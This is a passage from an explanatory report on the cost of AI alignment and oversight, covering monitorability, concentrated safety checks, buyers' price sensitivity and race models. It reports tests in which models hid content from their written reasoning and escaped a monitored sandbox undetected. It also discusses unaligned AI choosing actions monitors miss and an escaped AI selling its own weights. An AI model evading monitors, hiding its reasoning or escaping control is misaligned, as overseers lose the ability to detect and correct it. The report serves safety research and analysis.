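He thinks the tax is low for systems about as good as humans at research and strategic planning, because they have few ways to take over. Such a system would struggle to build its own power base. It could not easily set up a secret rival laboratory, because that would need so much computing. It might work against its developer from within, but the developer would be looking for this and could shut the system down.

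He expects the tax to fall again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory of alignment and developers would have had a lot of practice. He also thinks it must be possible to build a mind that does useful and safe thinking with little supervision, even if the first methods anyone finds require a lot of it.

In the middle period, AI is already dangerous and its research abilities may be very uneven. Whether this raises or lowers the tax depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. If a dollar buys *a* times as much capability research as before and *b* times as much safety research, then

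new tax = old tax × *a*/*b*.

Suppose the tax would be 20% without automation. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the tax rises to 100%. If those gains are reversed, it falls to 4%. In the first case, safety work costs half as much as before, but capability research costs only a tenth as much, so skipping safety would cut a developer's total spending by half, compared with a sixth before automation.

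Cotton-Barratt suspects that capability research will be easier to automate at first, because progress is easier to measure. An AI can try thousands of changes to a training method and keep those that improve a test score, but nobody has an equally good score for safety. Good safety work may also require philosophical judgment that capability research does not. He admits that safety research could pull ahead instead, particularly if people put resources into it. AI might also help people negotiate and enforce agreements, and if that help arrived before the peak, society could bear a higher tax.

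The weakest part of this argument may be the claim that the tax is low for human-level systems, because that claim depends on developers being able to see what their AI is doing. Recent evidence suggests that this is getting harder.

### Is oversight becoming more expensive?

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary of research by the UK's AI Security Institute, drew on 25 interviews with experts. It concluded that most oversight methods still worked well but depended on features of current models that might not last, such as readable reasoning. The research identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

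*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December some of those features were weakening faster than the institute had expected. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) introduces the findings, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

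In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an AI can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

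Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what causes such changes. They found that models with lower loss after the first round of training can reason better without writing anything down, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. Loss at OpenAI has recently fallen much faster than before, so reasoning that monitors cannot read may quickly become more common. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

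Some evidence is more reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that this ability declined with more training after the first round. This seems to conflict with the November finding about reinforcement learning, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This stage made three models easier to monitor after other training had made their reasoning less revealing. If it works for leading models, it would add to the cost of development instead of the cost of every task.

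None of this research estimates how much the loss of oversight would add to the overhead, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of misbehavior and adds 10% to the cost of a task. Two independent monitors then miss 1% and add 20%. If models improve until each monitor misses 30%, the developer needs four monitors to do as well, and they add 40%. In practice, monitors tend to share weaknesses, so adding more helps less than this. If a model can hide something from all of them, adding monitors doesn't help, and the developer has to pay for another method or accept less assurance.

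Researchers told the models in these tests to hide their reasoning or evade monitors, so the tests also do not measure how often models do so in ordinary use. A model that can deceive its developer might never do it, but the overhead could still rise, because a developer who used to rely on reading the model's reasoning would need another reason to trust it.

### Concentrating the cost

Even very expensive oversight might be affordable if few tasks need it. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes reserving expensive, specialized AI agents for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages.) He argues that people who worry about competition usually assume developers pay this safety tax equally on everything an AI does.

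To find the total cost, suppose ordinary treatment costs 1 per action, and a fraction *f* of actions get special treatment that costs *m* times as much. The average cost is

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × *m* = 1 + *f*(*m* − 1),

so the overhead is *h* = *f*(*m* − 1). A hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds 9.9% to the total, and on 1% of actions it adds 99%, which nearly doubles it. If some actions use more computing than others, *f* should be the share of computing rather than the share of actions.

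The formula also gives the highest multiplier that fits within a given overhead, which is 1 + *h*/*f*.

| Share of actions that get special treatment | Overhead if it costs 100 times as much | Highest multiplier for a 10% overhead | Highest multiplier for a doubled cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 101 | 1,001 |
| 0.8% | 79% | 13.5 | 126 |
| 1% | 99% | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 990% | 2 | 11 |

The 0.8% row comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used the company's Claude model to classify about a million actions by customers' agents. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This is only a rough guide to *f*. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is rarely catastrophic, so the share of actions that need the hundredfold cost could be much lower. But an action that looks reversible could still be part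 of something dangerous.

The extra money could pay for several monitors, or for a different model that developers have vetted more heavily or built to be more transparent. To decide where to spend it, Gooen suggests that developers either learn to recognize critical tasks or arrange the work so that only a few steps are critical. Companies already arrange their finances this way by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests. He also expects that if someone sold a much more reliable agent at a hundred times the price, customers would use it for some of their most important work without being told to.

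Developers already spend more on checking some AI activity than on the rest. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company checks its internal agents, first with probes, then with an AI reviewer, an AI investigator and finally people. Like Anthropic's latest filters, such a system is affordable if the early checks can clear most of the traffic.

### Can anyone recognize risky actions in advance?

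The best results are for obvious dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through, the researchers put a clearly dangerous command into one of the agent's permission requests. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew the code was not their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. But people also tire of approving requests, and after 50 or more, the testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands.

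The check uses a small amount of extra computing per action, but teams that adopted it completed about 25% more units of work, probably because they spent less time on approvals, so its overall overhead may be negative. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The check does much worse on ambiguous cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of an earlier version on 128 deliberately unclear requests. The check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, including some that never reached it. If special treatment removed all the risk from the actions it covered, a check that caught 89% of the actions it should stop would remove about nine-tenths of the risk, and one that caught 19% would remove less than a fifth.

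False alarms also make the policy more expensive. If the check catches a fraction *a* of risky actions and wrongly flags a fraction *b* of the others, the share that gets special treatment is

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

gu-log (2026), a blog, reports Anthropic's figures for an early version of the check. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The full check wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. Suppose a developer used this check to decide which actions get treatment that costs a hundred times as much, and 0.1% of actions are truly risky. Relying on the first stage alone would add about 850% to the total cost. The full check would add about 48%, nearly five times as much as the formula gives when recognition is perfect, and it would miss more of the risky actions.

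Measured miss rates may not be reliable either. Before a system is in use, developers have no real attacks to learn from, so they invent some. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated them. An unaligned AI that understood the system would have reason to choose the kind of action the monitor misses, or to do damage where it expected only the cheaper safeguards.

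### Harm from many small steps

Gooen accepts that his proposal would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doubts that it is. The proposal's success depends on both how rare critical actions are and how much less risky ordinary ones are. Suppose 0.1% of actions are critical and each of the others is a thousandth as risky. The ordinary actions are about a thousand times as numerous, so they account for about half of the total risk, and eliminating all the risk from critical actions would only halve the total. If each ordinary action is instead a millionth as risky, they account for only 0.1% of the total, and the proposal works very well.

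Small steps can also add up to something that none would cause alone. For example, an agent might make thousands of slight changes to the data used to train the next model. A reviewer could reverse any one of them, but together they could give the new model aims that nobody intended. Anthropic's 0.8% figure can't account for this because the company classified each action separately and couldn't see how customers' agents combined them.

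Developers could respond by checking the whole sequence before it has any lasting effect, such as before training on the altered data. That keeps *f* small but raises *m*, because the reviewer has to examine weeks of work instead of a single command. Such a check would do little about the gradual losses in Christiano's model, because if a system diverts a fifth of its effort on every task, no small set of actions contains most of the harm.

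### The risky share as AI does more AI research

Anthropic expects agents to take on riskier work. Almost half of the actions it studied were in software engineering, and customers were only beginning to use agents in fields such as finance, where mistakes can do more harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also mentions agents in critical infrastructure and in research on AI safety.

AI research could do the most to increase the share of AI work that needs special treatment. Gooen lists developing leading models among the tasks where reliability matters most, because a flaw could carry over into every later system. If such work grows from 0.1% to 10% of what AI does, and all of it costs a hundred times as much as ordinary work, the overhead rises from 10% to 990%. For the total cost to no more than double, the special treatment could cost at most 11 times as much as ordinary treatment. The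 share might stay small across the whole economy, but it could easily exceed 10% inside a leading AI company.

Most steps in AI research, such as summarizing a paper or plotting a result, are probably harmless. But they may be hard to separate from critical steps if an AI system chooses the experiments, writes the code and interprets the results. Cotton-Barratt's peak would come at about the same time, when AI does much of the research and is hard to oversee, so the risky share and the multiplier could rise together. If the share went from 0.1% to 1% while the multiplier went from 100 to 1,000, the overhead would grow from about 10% to about 1,000%. A developer could prevent much of this increase by arranging its research so that only a few steps, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, can do lasting damage.

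## Would users pay for alignment without being made to?

A user who only wants the most for their money may choose aligned AI, because unaligned AI puts part of its effort toward goals other than the user's. Christiano's model of efficiency and the retained share shows exactly when such a user should switch.

### The break-even point

Suppose the user's budget buys one unit of work from unaligned AI, and the user keeps a share *r* of it. The same budget buys 1/(1 + *h*) units from aligned AI, and the user keeps all of it. Aligned AI is the better buy when

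*r* < 1/(1 + *h*).

With a 10% overhead, the break-even share is 91%, so aligned AI is better if unaligned AI diverts more than 9% of its work. If alignment doubles the cost, the break-even share is 50%, and aligned AI is better only if unaligned AI diverts more than half of its work. At ten times the cost, the break-even share is 10%, and unaligned AI would have to divert more than 90% of its work for aligned AI to be better.

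Users therefore seem likely to pay a 10% overhead for aligned AI, since few employers would keep someone who spent a tenth of the week working for somebody else. The calculation assumes that users know what they are losing and that nobody else is harmed.

Suppose unaligned AI diverts 20% of its work. If aligned AI costs 10% more, the user would do better with it, but will realize this only if they notice at least 45% of the diversion. If aligned AI costs twice as much, a user whose unaligned AI diverts 60% of its work will switch only if they notice at least five-sixths of the diversion. Users can easily notice missing output by counting the finished contracts. It is much harder to notice that a purchasing agent favors a slightly overpriced supplier, or that a coding agent leaves a back door in its programs.

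Rare catastrophes are also hard to learn about. Suppose unaligned AI does $1 million worth of work a year for a company worth $100 million and has a small chance each year of ruining the company.

| Overhead | Work the company gives up each year by choosing aligned AI | Yearly chance of ruin above which aligned AI is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $91,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100% | $500,000 | 1 in 200 |
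| 900% | $900,000 | 1 in 111 |

A company that knew the odds should pay double for aligned AI to avoid an annual risk of an accident just above 1 in 200. But at those odds, 95% of companies that used unaligned AI would get through ten years without an accident, and they would probably conclude that it was safe. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so its self-interest in preventing an accident that costs the world $10 billion is no greater than in preventing one that merely bankrupts it.

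The result fails when the harm falls on other people, even if everyone knows about it. Suppose that for every 100 units of work, unaligned AI leaves its user with 95 and does harm worth 30 to others. At a 10% overhead, aligned AI leaves the user with 91, so the user chooses unaligned AI, although everyone together gets only 65 from it. At a doubled cost, aligned AI leaves the user with 50, and even a government that counted everyone's interests equally would choose unaligned AI, because 65 is more than 50. Making people pay a doubled cost would therefore have to be justified by a larger harm, such as a risk of permanently losing control.

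### AI as a share of a firm's costs

Most firms pay for much more than AI. If AI makes up a fraction *a* of a firm's total costs and the firm keeps using the same amount of AI, the overhead raises its total costs by *a* × *h*.

Doubling the cost of AI raises the total cost by 5% at *a* = 5% and by 80% at *a* = 80%. A firm might spend $95 to make a product it sells for $100. If AI accounts for 5% of its costs, doubling the price of AI brings them to $99.75, and the firm still makes a small profit. If AI accounts for 80%, its costs rise to $171. Even a 10% overhead would then add $7.60, turning the $5 profit into a loss.

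The formula overstates the damage if the firm can get by with less AI, and understates it if the firm's suppliers also pay the overhead and raise their prices.

When *a* is small, selfish firms have a good reason to pay for alignment. At *a* = 5%, doubling the cost of AI raises a firm's total costs by 5%, so alignment is worth paying for if it prevents expected losses greater than that. An agent with access to bank accounts or customer records can do far more damage than 5% of a firm's costs.

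In a competitive market, firms can tolerate less extra cost for alignment as AI takes over more of production. Suppose a firm spends $95 on people and $5 on AI, then automates and gets the same output for $5 of people and $20 of AI. AI's share of its costs rises from 5% to 80%. If aligned AI costs twice as much, the automated firm pays $45 in total, which is still less than half of what it paid before, so it would choose aligned AI over no AI. But a rival that uses unaligned AI pays $25 and can charge much less.

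### What price differences do buyers accept?

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models and switch between them easily. Its customers pay a 5.5% fee when they buy credits, so they evidently accept a small extra cost for convenience. They are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and are probably more price-sensitive than the average buyer.

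None of the studies measured alignment. Buyers choose models for capability, reliability and convenience, so their choices are at best indirect evidence of what they would pay for an AI that behaves well when nobody is checking.

In 2025, many buyers accepted large price differences between AI models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September of that year, when it handled just under 1% of the market. They compared open-weight models with closed ones, which only the developer and its partners can offer. Closed models cost about six times as much on average, yet they handled 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science.

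Some buyers paid more for a model that scored lower on tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% on the science test, while the open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 75%, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones got 63–88% less use than closed ones. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to better and cheaper open models would have saved buyers about $25 billion market-wide in 2025, assuming the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter. Nagle told MIT Sloan that most organizations don't need to pay six times as much for such a small improvement.

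The possible reasons include the trouble of switching, loyalty to a brand, distrust of foreign models and ignorance of the alternatives. Nagle and Yue could not separate them. Of these, trust is closest to alignment, but a customer who trusts a well-known company may just expect it to keep their data private and its servers running.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same gap. Open models were 87–90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured intelligence, but closed models still processed about 75% of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and only $0.16 for legal work, so high stakes don't reliably lead people to buy an expensive model.

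Habit may also matter. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. Habit would protect an aligned system that was already popular but make it harder for a new one to enter the market.

#### How many customers would leave?

Economists measure how use responds to price by elasticity, roughly the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. An elasticity of −1 means that a 10% price rise reduces use by about 10%.

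The estimates for AI differ widely because they measure different things. Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic for OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But expensive models also tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price. The study suggests that the response is also weak because code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars the AI costs. This explanation fits the cost-share formula.

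Demirer and colleagues removed most differences in quality by comparing companies that host the same open model. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an elasticity of −1.11. Some of this response may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses a host partly by price when customers haven't picked one. Lisk (2026) estimated demand for groups of models on OpenRouter and got an average elasticity of −0.78 or −1.10, depending on the assumed size of the market.

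The next table applies each estimate to the three overheads, assuming sellers pass on the whole cost. The figures for large overheads are rough because they extend the estimates far beyond ordinary price changes.

| Study | Comparison | Use lost at a 10% overhead | At a doubled cost | At a tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, not adjusted for quality | About 0.5% | 3–5% | 10–14% |
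| Lisk | Groups of models | 7–10% | 42–53% | 83–92% |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model from different hosts | 10% | 54% | 92% |

If customers can't tell whether a model is aligned, the comparison between hosts is probably the most relevant one, because an aligned model and an equally capable unaligned one would look to them like the same product at two prices. A seller who charged double would lose about half its business, and one who charged 10% more would lose about a tenth. If all sellers raised their prices together, the loss would be smaller, because many customers who leave one host go to another.

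#### Buyers became more price-conscious in 2026

Closed models charged large premiums in 2025, but their share of use has since fallen. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, put open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1% in mid-2026, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's sample. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models, many of them open and cheap, handled 61.2 trillion of the platform's 127 trillion tokens in one week of September, while American models handled 21.8 trillion.

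American firms also shifted towards Chinese models. A Chinese report from July 2026, 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, puts the Chinese models' share of those firms' tokens at 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and 46% at its recent peak. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the same month, gives a record of about 58%. The Chinese open models cost 60–90% less than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months. AI is presumably a large part of Lindy's costs, so the cost-share formula would predict this move.

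Agents may be making more firms resemble Lindy. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents sent 79% of tokens by November, up from 19% in December 2025. Weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over the year. An agent may call a model many times to finish one task and reread its own work dozens of times, so a price difference that hardly matters in a chat can add a lot to an agent's bill.

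But token shares exaggerate the change. If open models had 69% of tokens and still cost a sixth as much per token, closed models would still receive 73% of the money. Many buyers evidently still pay much more for closed models when they consider the work difficult or important.

A doubled cost therefore seems bearable for an aligned system that is also the best available, but hard to sustain if the system's only advantage is alignment that customers can't see. A developer can offer its most capable model only in an aligned form, so that customers who want the capability also pay for the alignment. This works only while no unaligned model is about as good.

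### Who gains from an unaligned system?

The break-even formula assumes that anyone willing to pay the overhead can buy aligned AI. A company that has fallen behind may not be able to. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) describes how an escaped AI could take advantage of this.

In their story, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to train Alice, an artificial general intelligence. Alice copies itself to the internet. The escaped copy pays no alignment tax, but Alpha has between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the copy. If both only reinvested what they had, the copy would need an enormous advantage to catch up.

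Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They calculate that the employee would catch up with the fund in 13 years by growing at twice its rate. That is right only if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. A commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that with ordinary annual returns of 10% for the employee and 5% for the fund, catching up would take nearly two centuries.

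But if the employee knows the fund's secret trading strategies, they can take something more valuable than the money and sell it to a competitor. Alice likewise has its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and these might be worth a large fraction of Alpha's future revenue.

Suppose a competitor called Beta wants to enter the market. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice's abilities is worth $1–3 trillion, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta gets 10–50% of what is left. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. Their assumptions give an upper limit of $750 billion, because half of $3 trillion is $1.5 trillion and Beta gets at most half of that.

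Even the corrected figure may be too high. Ben Pace, another commenter, noted that two sellers can undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of production, which would leave much less than half the profits. Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this works in practice and had found no data. Xu and Shulman also mentioned that Beta might lose customers who distrust a rogue AI, or face legal action for using stolen property. But Beta might also operate in a country where Alpha can't sell.

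Beta has a strong motive to deal with Alice even if alignment costs nothing. At the low end of the monopoly estimate, competition leaves $500 billion in profits, and Beta might get $250 billion. Beta would then lose $750 billion if it spent $1 trillion training its own aligned model, but it would make money by buying Alice's weights for anything less than $250 billion. Cutting the overhead from 100% to 10%, or even zero, would not change Beta's decision, but better security at Alpha or a credible threat of punishment might.

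The gains would go to Beta's owners, to customers who get a lower price, and to Alice, which could spend its payment on its own goals. Alpha would lose profits, and the public would face most of the danger. If AI at Alice's level did much of the world's work, Alice's share could be a significant fraction of the world's wealth.

Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo objected that counting resources misses the greater danger. An escaped AI might sabotage Alpha, and the copy still working there might refuse to cooperate. Kokotajlo compared Alice to the conquistadors, who defeated much larger societies with small forces. If that comparison holds, Alice might not need customers. But Xu and Shulman's argument requires only an AI that can bargain and a company willing to buy from it, which are much weaker assumptions than a conquest needs.

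### When lower legal risk pays for alignment

Aligned AI would save its users money overall if it reduced their legal costs by more than it added to their bill. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to design AI systems that follow the law. Such a system would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, for example, so the company using it should face fewer lawsuits.

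If aligned AI reduces expected legal costs by a fraction *L* of the cost of unaligned AI, its net overhead is *h* − *L*. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on unaligned AI, which has a 1% chance each year of leading to a $15 million judgment against the firm. If aligned AI reduces that chance to 0.2%, it saves an average of $120,000 a year, or 12% of what the firm spends on unaligned AI. A 10% overhead then becomes a net saving of 2%, but a doubled cost still leaves a net overhead of 88%. For the same reduction in risk to cover a doubled cost, the judgment would have to be $125 million.

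Using aligned AI saves a firm money on damages only if victims of unaligned AI could trace the harm to it and courts would make the firm pay. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying in full saves less.

Obeying the law also differs from doing what the user wants. A firm that profits from misleading its customers would lose sales if its AI system refused to mislead them, and would count those losses as part of the overhead. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a minimum rather than a complete solution, because a system could obey the law and still behave badly.

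### Can several misaligned AIs serve the user?

Users might get some of the benefits of alignment even if no provider sells an aligned model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can have this effect when the providers' biases cancel out.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical AI models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model values the patient's recovery but also favors its sponsor's drug. Suppose drug A would help the patient by 7 points and drug B by 5, and each model adds 4 points for its sponsor's drug. Company A's model values the drugs at 11 and 5, while company B's values them at 7 and 9. The averages, 9 and 7, are both 2 points too high, so they rank the drugs as the doctor would.

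The general condition is that a weighted sum of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, comes close to the user's utility:

*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*.

Here *u* is the value the user places on each outcome, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the values the *k* providers place on it, and no weight is negative. No single provider has to share the user's aims. The condition becomes easier to meet as more providers with different aims enter the market.

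In the model, each provider first commits to a way of conducting conversations, as a company does when it releases an AI model. The user then decides how to use the AI models and acts on what they learn. Anything that helps the user raises the weighted sum, so at least one provider must also gain. If that provider has the relevant information, it has a reason to reveal it even when the others would rather withhold it.

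Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result. In the first, if a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best, the user also learns this from the competing providers in every equilibrium (a situation where no provider would gain by changing its approach alone). In the second, the user is less calculating, honestly reports their current estimates, and usually but not always picks the action that looks best. This user does nearly as well, provided that an aligned model could have taught them roughly how good each action is. In the third, the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. This user also does nearly as well, whatever information the parties have.

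The researchers tested whether a mixture of models can match a user better than any one model does. They prompted a language model to play the human, reworded that prompt 100 ways to play imperfectly aligned AIs, and had them all judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mixture agreed with the "human" much more closely than any single version. They got similar results with movie ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. But rewording a prompt probably produces fairly random errors, which tend to cancel, whereas companies and AI systems may share biases.

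The drug example fails if the models share a bias. Suppose exercise would help the patient by 8 points, more than either drug, but would also reduce sales of every drug, so both models value it at only 4. Both value drug A at 7 or more, so drug A beats exercise however the models are weighted. Adding more drug companies wouldn't help if their models undervalued exercise in the same way. Unaligned AI systems might similarly all prefer outcomes that give AI more resources or less supervision.

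Competition also adds costs. Consulting two equally expensive models about every decision doubles the cost, so a user would do better to buy one aligned model if it costs less than twice as much as either of them. Testing several models and then using only one is cheaper, but the test has to measure how much the user would gain from each. It fails if a model behaves well during the test and badly afterwards.

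Even when the result holds, it protects only the user whose utility is in the equation. If a company doesn't care about the harm its AI does to other people, the providers competing for its business have no reason to care either.

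## Does competition push developers to skip the cost?

Developers who compete for customers have some reason to serve them well, but those racing to build the most powerful AI first may gain more by neglecting safety. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of such races, though none of those discussed here uses data on how AI companies have behaved. Most derive their results from assumptions about what developers want and where the danger comes from. The most detailed model uses numbers chosen to reproduce a scenario, so its outputs look more precise than the evidence behind them. Few of the models include an added cost for aligned AI, so applying them to a 10% increase or a doubling often requires converting that cost into lost speed.

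### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

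Suppose two such bitter rivals compete, μ is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning rather than losing raises its expected payoff by *s*, the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so the gain is 0.01*s*. But the team already wins half the time, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster when it does, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 0.5, so both teams choose half the possible safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had twice the expected payoff.

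When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, the general rule is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all teams' capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
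|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, but skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls when skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. It also falls when teams mind losing less, and it usually rises with the number of teams.

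The model doesn't include an overhead, but full safety lowers a team's score by one point. If the score measures months of progress, that point equals the lag calculated earlier. When *D* is four months, the lag is about 17 days for a 10% overhead and four months for a doubled cost. Two bitter rivals without information choose full safety only if μ is at least 2, which means the possible difference in their capabilities must be at least twice the lag. That is about five weeks for a 10% overhead and eight months for a doubled cost.

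When capabilities are public, the leader always wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader one month ahead of a bitter rival would therefore choose full safety at a 10% overhead and a quarter of full safety at a doubled cost. With no lead, it would choose no safety in either case. This is a harsh version of the earlier comparison between lead and lag, because the model treats zero safety as certain disaster.

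### When a small speed advantage wins everything

Another family of models has a parameter much closer to an overhead. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model in which a team that ignores safety develops *s* times as fast as a careful one but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its own gains. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues extended the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). If the overhead shows up entirely as slower work, a 10% overhead means *s* = 1.1 and a doubled cost means *s* = 2.

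In a short race for a very large prize, two careful teams tie and share it. Two careless teams also share it, but they get it *s* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, the teams do better by being careful if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize. Teams in the model tend to copy what has worked for others, so they become careless unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

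| Speed gained by skipping safety | Teams do better together if careful when risk exceeds | Teams actually become careful when risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% |

Cutting the overhead from 100% to 10% therefore does little to make teams careful. They still skip safety at any risk up to 70%, because being slightly faster wins the whole prize. If the runner-up got part of the prize, teams would lose much less from a small overhead than from a large one. So Christiano's argument that a 10% gap is easy to absorb depends on a market in which a small disadvantage means a small loss.

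The 50% in the table is also misleadingly high. In this model, a disaster harms only the careless teams, so doubling the speed is worth a 40% chance of disaster. Anyone who counted harm to the public would want the teams to be careful at a far lower risk.

Cimpeanu and colleagues ran simulations to test whether it matters which teams compete with each other. Arranging the teams in a regular grid made almost no difference. When a few teams had many more competitors than the rest, carelessness became much rarer, which suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through those few teams.

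### How much delay would a developer accept?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster developers go when they race than under a common rule. In the model, three labs take AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capabilities research. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, and each lab contributes a third of the danger. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

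Racing labs put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe. They can still finish with so little because their computing doubles every six months.

Gan measures the incentive to race by how much cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the period) must fall before a lab will accept another month of delay. A lab under the common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month, while a racing lab requires 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two labs, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

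The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on which of two causes is removed first. If the contest disappeared first, 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule would close. If the labs first took full account of the danger their own work creates, the contest would explain only 39% of the gap. The shares differ because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as easily tempted by the prize. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the shares fall to 69% and 20% and their average to 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger cause on average.

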